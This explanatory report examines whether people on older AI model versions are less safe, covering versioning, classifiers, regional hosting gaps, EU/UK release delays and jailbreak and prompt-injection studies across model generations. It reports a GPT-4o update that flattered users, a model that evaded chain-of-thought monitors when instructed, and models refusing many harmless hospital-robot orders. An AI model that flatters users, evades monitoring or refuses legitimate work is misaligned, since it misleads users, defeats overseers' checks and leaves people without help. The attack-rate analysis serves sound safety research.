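# Are users safer on newer AI models? Release delays, slow retirements and the risks of older versions

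## Model versions, safeguards and the ways users end up behind

A large language model is a program that produces text or computer code, or operates other software, by passing a user's input through billions of numbers called weights. A company sets the weights during training and then sells access to the model through an app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or through an API, a connection that other companies' software can call. Companies release new models every few months and keep offering the old ones. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. All five were still available in early December, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the oldest version's retirement date as "not sooner than" February 2027.

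People with similar needs therefore use models of very different ages. Some keep an old version because they have built something on it. Others have no choice, because the company does not sell the newest model in their country or cannot run it where their data has to stay. Users of older models are sometimes less safe, as people with out-of-date phone software usually are. But a newer model can also turn out worse than the one before it, and a company can often fix the safeguards around an old model without changing the model itself.

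### What a version is

A model version, or snapshot, is one fixed release with its own name and often a date. For example, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A snapshot's weights do not change after release. A company could keep training the model and swap in new weights under the same name, but each round of training changes the model's behaviour in ways its makers cannot fully predict. Instructions that a business has tuned to one set of weights may fail on the next, and the safety tests a company ran before release apply only to the weights it tested.

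In 2025 Anthropic advised developers to name a specific snapshot in finished products to get "consistent behavior". Software that does this has a pinned version, meaning it keeps calling the same snapshot even after newer ones are released. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a model ID refers to the same weights for as long as the ID exists, and any update gets a new ID. This also applies to IDs without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, which developers often mistake for a pointer to the latest release.

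Some model names refer to different versions over time. For example, developers can use OpenAI's chat-latest, which points to the model running in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a new snapshot under that name on 24 November 2026. The same happens with product names in consumer apps. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Three days later the company began restoring an earlier version, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Someone who opened the app every day that week could have used both versions under the same name without choosing either.

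### Safeguards in the weights and around them

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. How well it protects someone on an old version depends largely on where it is applied.

Some safeguards are trained into a model's weights. During training, a company can reward the model for declining to help with a weapon or for ignoring hostile instructions in a web page. Strengthening these safeguards takes more training, which changes the weights and so produces a new version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, credits new training techniques for Astra's greater resistance to attack. People who stay on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, do not get the benefit of that training.

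Other safeguards stand around the model, and a company can change them while the weights stay as they are:

- A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones.
- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation.
- Account monitoring means keeping logs of use and searching them for signs of abuse.

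Anthropic tells developers that the classifiers around a model ID can change even though the weights cannot. Similarly, Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, announcing that the "first fix" for GPT‑4o's flattery was a changed system message. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists further remedies, including changes to both system prompts and training.

Classifiers mainly guard against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks that their classifiers had not been trained on, all aimed at getting information about chemical weapons. Adding the classifiers raised the share of attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage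 points and used 23.7% more computing. Sharma and colleagues train their classifiers on examples that another model writes from a list of plain-language rules, so when a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and train a new classifier without changing the model it protects.

A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two successive classifier systems around one model, Claude Opus 4, a snapshot of May 2025. The later system relied on a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a snapshot of October 2025, so the classifier was some months newer than the model it protected. Attackers working for bounties found serious vulnerabilities in both systems at about the same rate, roughly 0.009 per thousand queries, and the later system cost less than a fifth as much to run. They had found vulnerabilities at about twice that rate in an older design,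 tested around a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues do not think the change of model affects the comparison much, because they believe the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifier.

If that is right, an old model behind a new classifier may be about as hard to misuse as a new model. However, Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, and their attackers sought help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weapons classifier would not protect a person whose assistant writes insecure code.

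A version's age is also a poor guide to its safeguards, because a company can give different models different ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from June 2026, share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI likewise matched the safeguards in its GPT-5.6 family to each model's capabilities.

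### Four ways of ending up behind

Users most obviously end up behind when nobody sells a new model in their country. The company may wait for legal clearance or stay out of the market, or the government may forbid the release, and people who live there can do little about it. The release delay is the time between a model's release in the United States and its release elsewhere. A lagging jurisdiction is a country or bloc where new models arrive late or never.

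Hosting is less visible. A hospital, bank or ministry may be free to buy the newest model and still be unable to use it, because the law or a contract requires its data to stay inside certain borders and no data centre there runs that model. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, publishes a list of what it runs where. In June 2026 Microsoft offered these as the newest general-purpose OpenAI models (the dates are those of the snapshots):

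| Where the data must be processed | Pay per use | Reserved capacity |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | none | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
| Anywhere in the EU | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
| No restriction | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |

South African customers whose data could not leave the country were on a model almost two years older than GPT-5.5, which was available to customers whose data could. In Britain, customers large enough to reserve capacity got a model eleven months newer than the one available to customers who paid by use.

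OpenAI's own service had similar gaps in November 2026. For customers in the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Canada and several other countries, OpenAI could store data locally but not process it there. In the United Arab Emirates it could do both, but it processed text locally only with GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-6.1 was already on sale. The choice of region also affects how OpenAI monitors for abuse. By default it keeps logs of prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but customers who choose a region such as the United Kingdom or Japan must accept settings that leave nearly all of that content out of the logs. These customers also take on responsibility for their own users' conduct.

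Gaps of this kind can close, as when Microsoft added a zone in July 2026 that keeps processing within the Asia-Pacific region, but they can also last more than a year. In April 2025 a customer asked Microsoft when a new speech-recognition model would be available with EU-only processing, since his company was using the older Whisper in the meantime (Jurriaan, 2025, *gpt-4o-transcribe availability within EU data zone*). Fourteen months later Microsoft still offered the new model only to customers who let their data leave the EU.

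Software pinned to one model version falls behind even where every model is on sale. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer whose product ran on an August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 mini had received notice of its retirement and could not tell whether the undated name, gpt-5-mini, would keep working. OpenAI is shutting down both. People who use such a product usually don't know which model version it runs on. The product can stay on that version until the company retires the model, which companies announce some months ahead. Even then, the old version may remain available, because cloud firms such as Amazon set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they resell, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

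A downloaded copy of an open-weight model may never be retired, because anyone can run the weights on their own machines and the maker cannot recall or update them. The copy also runs without the maker's classifiers and monitoring, unless the operator sets up something equivalent. After OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o, a commentator named Roetzer pointed out in a Marketing AI Institute article that nobody could have rolled back an open model that way. An operator can respond to a flaw by retraining the model or putting a new classifier in front of it, but has to learn of the flaw first.

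### When being behind does harm

Being behind makes someone less safe only if three things are true together:

1. The lag is real and long enough to matter.
2. The newer version is safer in the relevant respect.
3. The fix does not reach the old version by another route.

A lag of a few days rarely gives an attacker much time, and it can spare users a bad update. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, so users in a country where it was due a week later might never have received it.

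Whether a newer version is safer depends on the risk. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to turn the model against its user. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. It is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI checks for signs of trouble, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to. Astra therefore makes more sense for a firm worried about prompt injection than for one that relies on reading the model's reasoning.

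Developers can also fix a problem by changing the safeguards around a model. Anthropic, for instance, added a classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of a reported bypass, without changing the model itself. Not all old versions get such fixes. Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates, but the definition doesn't make clear whether this includes updates to the classifiers around it.

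When all three conditions hold, a simple product gives the size of the damage:

*extra harm = users affected × days of lag × (harmful events per user per day on the old version − the same rate on the new version)*

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200,000 people in one country wait 90 days for a new version of an e-mail assistant. Each receives a message with a hidden attack once every 10,000 days on average. The attack works 3% of the time on the old version and 1% of the time on the new one, a difference of two successful attacks per million user-days. The delay covers 18 million user-days, so it leads to 36 extra successful attacks. If the company adds a classifier to the old version on day 30 and this halves the difference, the total falls to 24. If the new version is weaker against the attack, the result is negative, meaning the delay prevented some harm.

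The percentages in that example are attack success rates, the share of attempts that produce a harmful result. Researchers measure these rates, but it is much harder to find out how often ordinary people encounter attacks. Without that number, a large gap in a laboratory test may mean thousands of incidents or none.

### Harm to the user and harm to others

The formula works best for harm to the user, such as when an assistant follows malicious instructions in a web page, gives bad medical advice, or writes code with a security hole. Other people may also be harmed, for example if the code runs a shop or the assistant has access to a mailbox containing their letters, but the number of such events still grows with the number of people using the weaker version and how long they use it.

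A person who wants to misuse a model, for help with a cyberattack or a weapon, can choose the version and will pick whichever is easiest to misuse. Someone in San Francisco, where every new model is on sale, can still call an old snapshot that its maker has not retired, and the victims may live anywhere. A release delay in one country therefore adds little to this danger. The danger depends on how long the old version stays in service anywhere and whether the company keeps up the safeguards around it.

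An old model is usually also less useful to an attacker, so jailbreaking one may give them much less than jailbreaking the newest version. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack skills, which GPT-5.6 did not reach. Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but its score fell to 49% and 32.3% when Cunningham and colleagues asked the questions through two different jailbreaks.

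## Release delays in the EU and UK since 2018

Late releases of AI models are unusually well documented in the European Union and the United Kingdom. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. In the first five months of 2026, every publicly released model reached both the EU and the UK on time.

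### What GovAI counted

The researchers measured delay against the American release, so a model held back everywhere, for instance to finish its safety tests, does not count as late. They also combined late models and models that never arrived into one percentage. The 11% could be mostly short delays or mostly models that never arrived, which would have very different effects on safety.

Every release also counts equally, whether few people used the model or it powered a product with hundreds of millions of users. To see whether Europeans missed the most important models, the researchers looked separately at whichever model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of many benchmarks. The UK got every top-ranked model without delay. The only delay in the EU was 71 days for Claude 3 Opus, and it affected only the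 web app.

Meta raises the averages because it had the highest rates of the four companies. About 26% of its releases arrived late in the EU or never arrived, compared with about 15% in the UK. The rate for the other three companies together must therefore be below 11%, so Europeans who used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini faced delays less often than the headline figure suggests.

GovAI's count of releases doesn't show how many people waited or what they used in the meantime. Of the factors in the earlier formula for extra harm, it helps estimate only the days of lag. The count also covers only four American companies and two rich markets. It leaves out Microsoft and Apple, although Fortune (2025) listed Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features among the AI products that had come late to Europe.

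### Why the models came late

GovAI's researchers list 68 cases of delay or non-release. This total is consistent with the two percentages if a model that came late to both the EU and the UK counts as two cases, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. The researchers judge regulation to be the main cause in 56 cases (82%). In nine others, the main cause seems to have been something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three cases fall in neither group.

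The researchers worked from public sources and call their attributions tentative. This caution is justified because these sources include companies' own statements, and a company that dislikes a law has an incentive to blame it for a delay that also had other causes. In the 56 cases, regulation was probably the largest factor, but the model might have been late even without the law.

The main law involved is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. A company needs a legal ground for using personal data, must tell people how it uses their data, and must in many cases let them object. These rules are hard to apply to language models because companies train them on huge collections of text and images, much of it about identifiable people who never dealt with the company. GovAI's researchers found that training on personal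 data was the main obstacle. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced higher barriers than text models, perhaps because a face or voice identifies a person directly.

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but had fewer delays than the EU. The researchers attribute this to EU regulators enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to explain what they meant for language models. If that is right, much of the delay came from uncertainty about the rules, which a regulator can reduce without lowering the standard of protection. Delays became rarer over the period, which gives this explanation some support. The researchers think the decline may reflect clearer guidance, but they also point out that the companies grew from research organizations into businesses with proper compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere.

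The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. The Act had little chance to do so, because its provisions on general-purpose models came into force in August 2025 and applied for only the last ten months of the period. Regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after the period had ended. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

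Press coverage overstated the finding. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) opens with the claim that EU data protection rules are stalling AI adoption and leaving 11% of advanced releases delayed or blocked. But the 11% includes delays with other causes, and release dates don't measure adoption, since a country could get every model on the first day and hardly use them.

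By 2026 the barriers to European access had changed. Several of that year's models, including GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, were available only to selected organisations under trusted-access programmes. The researchers did not count these as public releases. They suggest that US national security policy may now restrict European access more than European regulation does, because US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, a model it had already released widely.

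### The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic announced the Claude 3 family on 4 March 2024. According to AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), a reprint of the company's announcement, the API was open in 159 countries and already offered Opus, the most capable of the three models, and Sonnet, the middle one. Developers in the EU could use Opus as soon as Americans could, but the Claude website was not yet open to EU users. TNW's *Europe, meet Claude* (2024) reports that the technology news site's journalists tried the website in March and saw a message that the model was not yet accessible in their region. The website and the iPhone app opened to EU users on 14 May, 71 days after the announcement.

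The wait therefore affected only people who wanted to use Claude directly and could not program. According to The Decoder, some of them got around the block with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. When the website opened, Opus was available only to subscribers paying €18 a month plus tax, and everyone else got Sonnet with a daily limit. So the wait for Opus, then the world's top-ranked model, affected would-be subscribers in the EU, and their number is unknown.

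EU users weren't stuck on an old Claude during the wait, because the EU had never had a Claude app. They used ChatGPT or another rival, or did without. Whether the wait made them less safe therefore depends on how Claude 3 compared with those rivals in the spring of 2024, not with earlier Claude models. Davies (2024), in *OpenAI rival Anthropic launches chatbot Claude in Europe*, reports that Claude 3 showed less bias than earlier Claude models on a standard test. That result would matter to someone upgrading from Claude 2, but it doesn't help in judging whether someone in Spain who used ChatGPT for those ten weeks was less safe.

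The delays probably did little harm to security. A firm that builds a customer-service assistant on an easily attacked model can expose thousands of other people's records, but such firms did not have to wait for newer models.

Media reports cited in heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* attributed the delay to stricter European data protection rules. Anthropic's changes at the launch fit that explanation. The Decoder reports new terms of service and a new privacy policy, under which an Irish subsidiary became the data controller (the body legally answerable for personal data) for users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Data protection rules would also explain why developers did not have to wait, because a business that builds on the API takes on much of the legal duty towards its own users, whereas Anthropic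 owes that duty directly to people who use its app. However, a company may rewrite its terms for any launch, so this evidence is circumstantial, as it often is when a delay is attributed to regulation.

### Meta's image-reading models

The longest gap concerns Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. In June 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed complaints in eleven European countries against Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta paused the plan in Europe. In July Meta said it would withhold its future multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, from the EU to avoid charges, bans or fines under privacy law. Llama 3.1, a text-only model released that month, was available in Europe.

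Meta's EU exclusion for multimodal models took effect with Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024. Section 1(a) of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives the licensee a free, "worldwide" right to use, copy, modify and distribute the models, but a later clause makes Meta's acceptable use policy part of the agreement. That policy, quoted in Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, withdraws these rights for multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. It exempts end users of products or services that contain such a model. Hugging Face, the site from which most developers download open-weight models, displayed a notice that Meta did not allow access from the EU.

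Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same clause with only the version number changed, but its effect was much larger. Llama 3.2 included small text-only models that anyone in the EU could use. The policy for Llama 3.3 also has the clause, but when a developer asked on Hugging Face whether it applied to the 70-billion-weight model, someone from Meta replied that this model was text only (ptrdvn, *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*). The models Meta released as Llama 4 in April 2025 all take images as input, so an EU company that follows the licence cannot use any Llama model newer than Llama 3.3, which was released in December 2024.

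The restriction turns on where a company is based, and its consequences are odd. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* sets out who may do what:

| Who | What Meta allows with the multimodal Llama models |
|---|---|
| Company based in the EU | No running, modifying or distributing; it may use someone else's product that contains one |
| EU resident, for private purposes | The same |
| EU resident employed by a non-EU company | Use within that job |
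| Non-EU company with developers in an EU office | Full use, including by those developers |
| Non-EU company with an EU affiliate | Full use, but the affiliate may not help to develop or distribute |
| Non-EU company selling into the EU | Sale of products that contain the models |

Llama 4's licence allows an American company to have engineers in Berlin build an image-reading product on the model and sell it to a Berlin hospital, but doesn't allow a German company with the same engineers to do so. The hospital's patients may therefore have their scans read by a model that GovAI would presumably list as withheld from the EU. The restriction also covers a different area from data protection law. As worded, it doesn't cover Norway, where the GDPR applies, or Britain, which has nearly the same rules.

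Meta's restriction also covers Llama Guard 3 Vision, part of its Llama Guard family of safety classifiers, which developers can download and place in front of any model. Llama Guard 3 Vision checks prompts that combine text and images, labels them safe or unsafe, and identifies the kind of harm involved. The model card in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* repeats the EU exclusion in full. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, also reads images and comes under the Llama 4 licence, according to NVIDIA. It is debatable whether a separate classifier counts as one of the "multimodal models included in Llama 4", but a cautious lawyer at an EU company would probably assume that it does.

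Meta's restriction on image-reading versions of Llama Guard is the clearest case in the European record of people going without a safety tool that others can use for free. The loss is limited because EU companies may not run Meta's own image-reading models either, so they don't need to guard them. The restriction affects companies that run another maker's image-reading model and want a free classifier for it. They can use a different maker's classifier, build one, or use a text-only version of Llama Guard, which the restriction does not cover but which would miss an instruction hidden in a picture. European security researchers are also at a disadvantage because they need Meta's permission to study these models on their own machines. Meta invites researchers and public bodies to apply and decides case by case.

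The restrictions were still in Meta's FAQ in August 2026, 23 months after Llama 3.2 came out. They name only Llama models, and Meta has since released a newer family, Muse. GovAI's researchers found that none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the first five months of 2026, so the Llama exclusion now looks like a leftover restriction on Meta's older models.

### Why nobody can patch a downloaded copy

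If researchers find an image that reliably makes a Llama model ignore its safeguards, Meta cannot update the copies that people have already downloaded or put a classifier in front of them. Meta also states that it has no access to a downloaded model's inputs or outputs, so it cannot watch for attacks or find out who is vulnerable.

Meta can train new weights and publish them under a new name. Every operator then has to hear about the flaw, download the replacement, test it with their own software and switch over. Many operators will have trained their copy further on their own data, and they have to repeat that training on the new weights or keep the flawed model. The new weights also change more than the flaw, whereas a security fix for ordinary software may alter only a few lines of code. Patch lag, the time between the release of a fix and its installation, therefore depends entirely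 on the operator and may never end.

Meta also supplies Llama 3.2 "as is", without warranties, and its licence makes the licensee solely responsible for deciding whether the model is fit to use. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, who must then delete the model, but the licence has no procedure for recalling a faulty model. Meta can also stop offering a version, which affects new users but doesn't remove existing copies. For example, it no longer lists Llama 3.1 70B for download and recommends Llama 3.3 70B instead.

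The exclusion also means that an EU company has no right to install Llama 4, even if its better training fixes a weakness in Llama 3.3. The company can put its own classifier in front of Llama 3.3, retrain that model, or switch to another maker's model, but each option costs more than downloading a new version. The exclusion matters for safety only if Llama 4 is harder to attack than Llama 3.3.

Some of these difficulties disappear when a cloud company runs the model. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others host Llama, and a host can filter requests or change the version for all its customers at once, though the customers then depend on the host to do so.

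### On sale in Europe, hosted elsewhere

GovAI found no late public releases in early 2026, but there can still be large gaps in regional hosting, and these follow a different pattern from late releases. Britain had fewer late releases than the EU, yet in Microsoft's list for June 2026, British pay-as-you-go customers who needed local processing had an older model than their EU counterparts. The EU's size may be part of the reason, since Microsoft can process EU data in any of several member states.

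Vendors also mean different things by regional hosting. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* distinguishes control over where the company stores prompts and answers from control over where Claude processes them, which it calls inference residency. A customer with only the first can have its data stored in Europe but processed elsewhere, which may not be enough for a bank or hospital. Anthropic offers processing within the EU and the wider European Economic Area. The European Parliament, which has used Claude to make 2.1 million archive documents more accessible, gets the model through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. An institution in that position has to wait for Anthropic to release a new version and for Amazon to install it in a suitable region.

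The organisations affected tend to hold the most sensitive records, so a successful attack on them would do more damage than one on a casual chatbot user. But they use the older version because they or their regulators insisted on keeping the data from going abroad, as a protection. Moving it abroad to use a newer model would reduce one risk but add another.

### What Europeans get for waiting

Bard, Google's chatbot and the forerunner of Gemini, is the best example of a delay that led to changes in the product. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google for the whole EU, complained before the planned launch that it had not received a detailed briefing or seen an assessment of the risks to personal data, as Android Authority reports. Google postponed the launch. When Bard launched in July 2023, users could see how Google used their data, opt out of some uses, and decide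 whether Google kept their conversations, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2023). Google also agreed to review the service and report to the regulator after three months.

Consumer and privacy groups think gains of this kind justify a delay. A regulator has the most leverage before a launch, when the company still wants something from it. Afterwards, millions of people may already have entered details of their health or marriages, and once a company has trained a model on personal data, it cannot easily remove that data. Many people who will never use the app also bear some of the risk of an early launch because their posts and photographs were used in training, and they get none of the benefit.

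Companies and their supporters answer that Europeans lose useful products and gain little protection. Fortune made this case in January 2025, when OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in both the EU and the UK, and warned that the region was falling behind. Meta complained that it could not be sure a multimodal model would escape a fine. Companies also point to the safeguards in their products. At Claude's European launch, an Anthropic spokesperson told Davies that the company had designed Claude to avoid bias and hate speech, banned its use in political campaigns and built systems to detect influence operations. If those measures work, a delay leaves people with whatever they used before instead of a product with good safeguards. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, takes a more moderate position in comments to Markeviciute, asking policymakers to treat delayed access as one drawback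 among others when they design and apply the rules.

The two sides mostly discuss different harms. The groups want to prevent the misuse of personal data, and the companies stress lost access. A comparison would need an estimate of how many people were harmed because they used an older or different model during a delay, and neither argument includes one.

The benefits to users differed from case to case. Bard's users received controls they could see and use. EU users of Claude got new terms and a company in Ireland responsible for their data, after a wait that did most of them little harm. The Llama exclusion is much harder to defend as protection. Any photographs of Europeans in the training data are still there, and the models still reach Europeans inside products built by non-European companies. European companies that cannot run the models also lose the image-reading safety classifier.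 But Meta chose this arrangement to limit its own legal risk, and no regulator designed it to protect anyone.

Bard's three-month review also suggests that protection and speed conflict less than either side tends to assume, because a regulator can attach conditions to a launch and check afterwards that they are met. EU lawmakers have been moving towards the companies' position. In July 2026 the European Parliament was considering the Digital Omnibus, a package that would make the data rules easier for AI developers to work with.

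## Jailbreak tests on successive generations of models

Waiting for a new model makes people less safe only if that model resists attack better than the one they already use. Researchers mostly find that newer models do, though the size of the gain varies with the company, the kind of attack and the safeguards around the model. One of the most striking figures may not compare successive models.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

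The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests in which staff at the government body posed as attackers and measured how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. On one leading system, a publicly known attack still worked and got past the safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes. Getting past those safeguards on another leading system, released six months later, required a new attack and more than seven hours of work, about 40 times the effort.

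The institute doesn't name the two systems or their makers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Xander Davies (2025) calls them only "two different models". They may come from different companies, so part of the gap may reflect differences between companies rather than change over time. Davies also compared the latest models of several companies and found that some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. A user who stayed with one company over those six months could have seen all of the 40-fold improvement or none of it.

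The seven hours of work also needs to be done only once. After someone publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can use it within minutes until the company blocks it, which is how the first system was broken so quickly.

The institute credits the progress to companies' specific work on safeguards. Companies trained models to reason about safety rules before answering, added classifiers that monitor conversations, and found and fixed universal jailbreaks faster. A more capable model isn't necessarily more robust. In a public attack contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, a security firm, a model's score on a hard science test barely predicted how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, so the score accounted for about a tenth of the variation between models).

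Most of the progress was in safeguards against biological misuse. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. A newer system with excellent biological safeguards may therefore offer no more protection against AI-written fraud or harassment. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

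### The same tests on older and newer models

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 in charge of a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model the same 270 harmful orders, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another patient's medicine. A separate model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models broke them 54.4% of the time, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%.

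Newer models tended to have lower violation rates. Nakao and Takemoto found a Spearman's rank correlation of −0.612 between release date and violation rate. A correlation of −1 would mean that each newer model had a lower rate than all the older ones, and 0 would mean that there was no consistent trend.

That figure probably overstates how much an upgrade helps a typical user. Proprietary models had a median violation rate of 23.7%, against 72.8% for open-weight models, and more of the recent models in the sample are proprietary, which probably makes the combined correlation stronger. When Nakao and Takemoto looked at the two groups separately, the correlation weakened to −0.403 for the 26 proprietary models and −0.463 for the 46 open-weight ones. For a business that already buys from OpenAI or Anthropic, −0.403 is the better guide, and a correlation of that size allows many exceptions. Claude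 and GPT models improved fairly steadily with release date, while Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen improved less regularly.

Some of the improvement came with more refusals of harmless orders. Nakao and Takemoto tested the models on a harmless version of every harmful order. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, both more than other Claude models. A hospital robot that refuses legitimate instructions could also hurt patients.

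The researchers also tested a simple fix that any operator of an old model could apply. For the 17 models with the worst results, they added a reminder to behave responsibly to the system prompt and to each order. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and one small medical model began refusing nearly all harmless orders.

Nakao and Takemoto did not disguise their orders, so their study is more informative about a careless or malicious person instructing a robot than about a skilled attacker.

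*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested disguised requests by running 60 harmful questions through each of 11 published jailbreak methods and trying the results on eight GPT models and four Llama models. Attacks succeeded less often against newer models, most clearly within the same family. The within-family comparison is close to the one that matters for someone stuck on an old GPT or Llama version.

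Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model understood the harmful question and answered it completely. They collected 330 answers from GPT-4o mini in which the model had not plainly refused, and human reviewers judged 73 of them (22%) to be real successes. Judging by the accuracy figures they report for other researchers' scoring methods, one method would have counted none of the 330 as successes and another would have counted 305. Attack success rates for an old model in one paper and a new model in another may therefore differ only because the researchers scored the answers differently.

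Under the strict rule, small models sometimes looked safer than large ones because they could not follow complicated jailbreaks and gave useless answers. A weak old model can therefore get a good score without having good safeguards.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, show that the trend is uneven across companies and attacks. They ran 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025. On average, the attacks succeeded 59.2% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and 16.8% of the time against its o1-mini, from 2024. But the average was about 62% for both DeepSeek-v3, also from 2024, and a small Mistral model from 2023. Alibaba's Qwen3 was slightly more vulnerable than a smaller Qwen model from the year before.

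Averages also hide attacks that an upgrade does little to stop. One attack that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 95% of the time never worked on o1-mini. Another attack's success rate fell only from 83% to 68.5%, so someone who knew that attack would have found the newer model almost as easy to misuse.

Xu and colleagues also tested how well added safeguards protect an old model, the 2023 Mistral model. A version of Meta's Llama Guard classifier cut attack success rates by 21% to 99%, depending on the attack. Another filter, Hidden State Guard, stopped most of the attacks almost completely. Xu and colleagues list both filters as working with different models and needing no access to the protected model's weights, so a business that has to keep an old model could add either one.

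### Prompt injection in successive versions

Prompt injection affects people on old versions more directly than jailbreaks do. An attacker who hides instructions in a public web page reaches every assistant that reads the page, and whether the attack works depends on the version each user has.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) alongside its predecessor, Opus 4.8 (May 2026), and reported the results in the Opus 5 system card, the safety report published with the model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. The safeguards are classifiers that check material before the model acts on it and, for browsing, another classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

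| Task | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 2.09% | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer | 7.14% | 0.54% | 5.11% | 0.25% |
| Browsing the web | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0.08% | 0% |

Without added safeguards, the rate was about 90% lower for the newer model in all three settings. A user who got Opus 5 two months late would have gone without a large improvement during that time.

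How much of that improvement reached people in practice depended on the task, because safeguards around the model made up for an old version in browsing but fell well short in coding and operating a computer. For browsing, the old model with safeguards was far more secure than the new model without them, and the two protected versions differed by a single successful attack in 1,290 attempts. Anthropic's own browsing product always runs with at least some of these safeguards. For coding and operating a computer, the old model with safeguards was still easier to attack than the new one without any.

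These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier example if the delayed product is a browsing assistant instead of an e-mail assistant. Again, 200,000 people wait 90 days and each meets an attack once every 10,000 days, which makes 1,800 attacks in total. Delaying the move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would lead to about 500 extra successful attacks without added safeguards, and one or two with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. Real totals would probably be lower in both cases, because Anthropic used attacks by professionals and made sure that the model saw every one.

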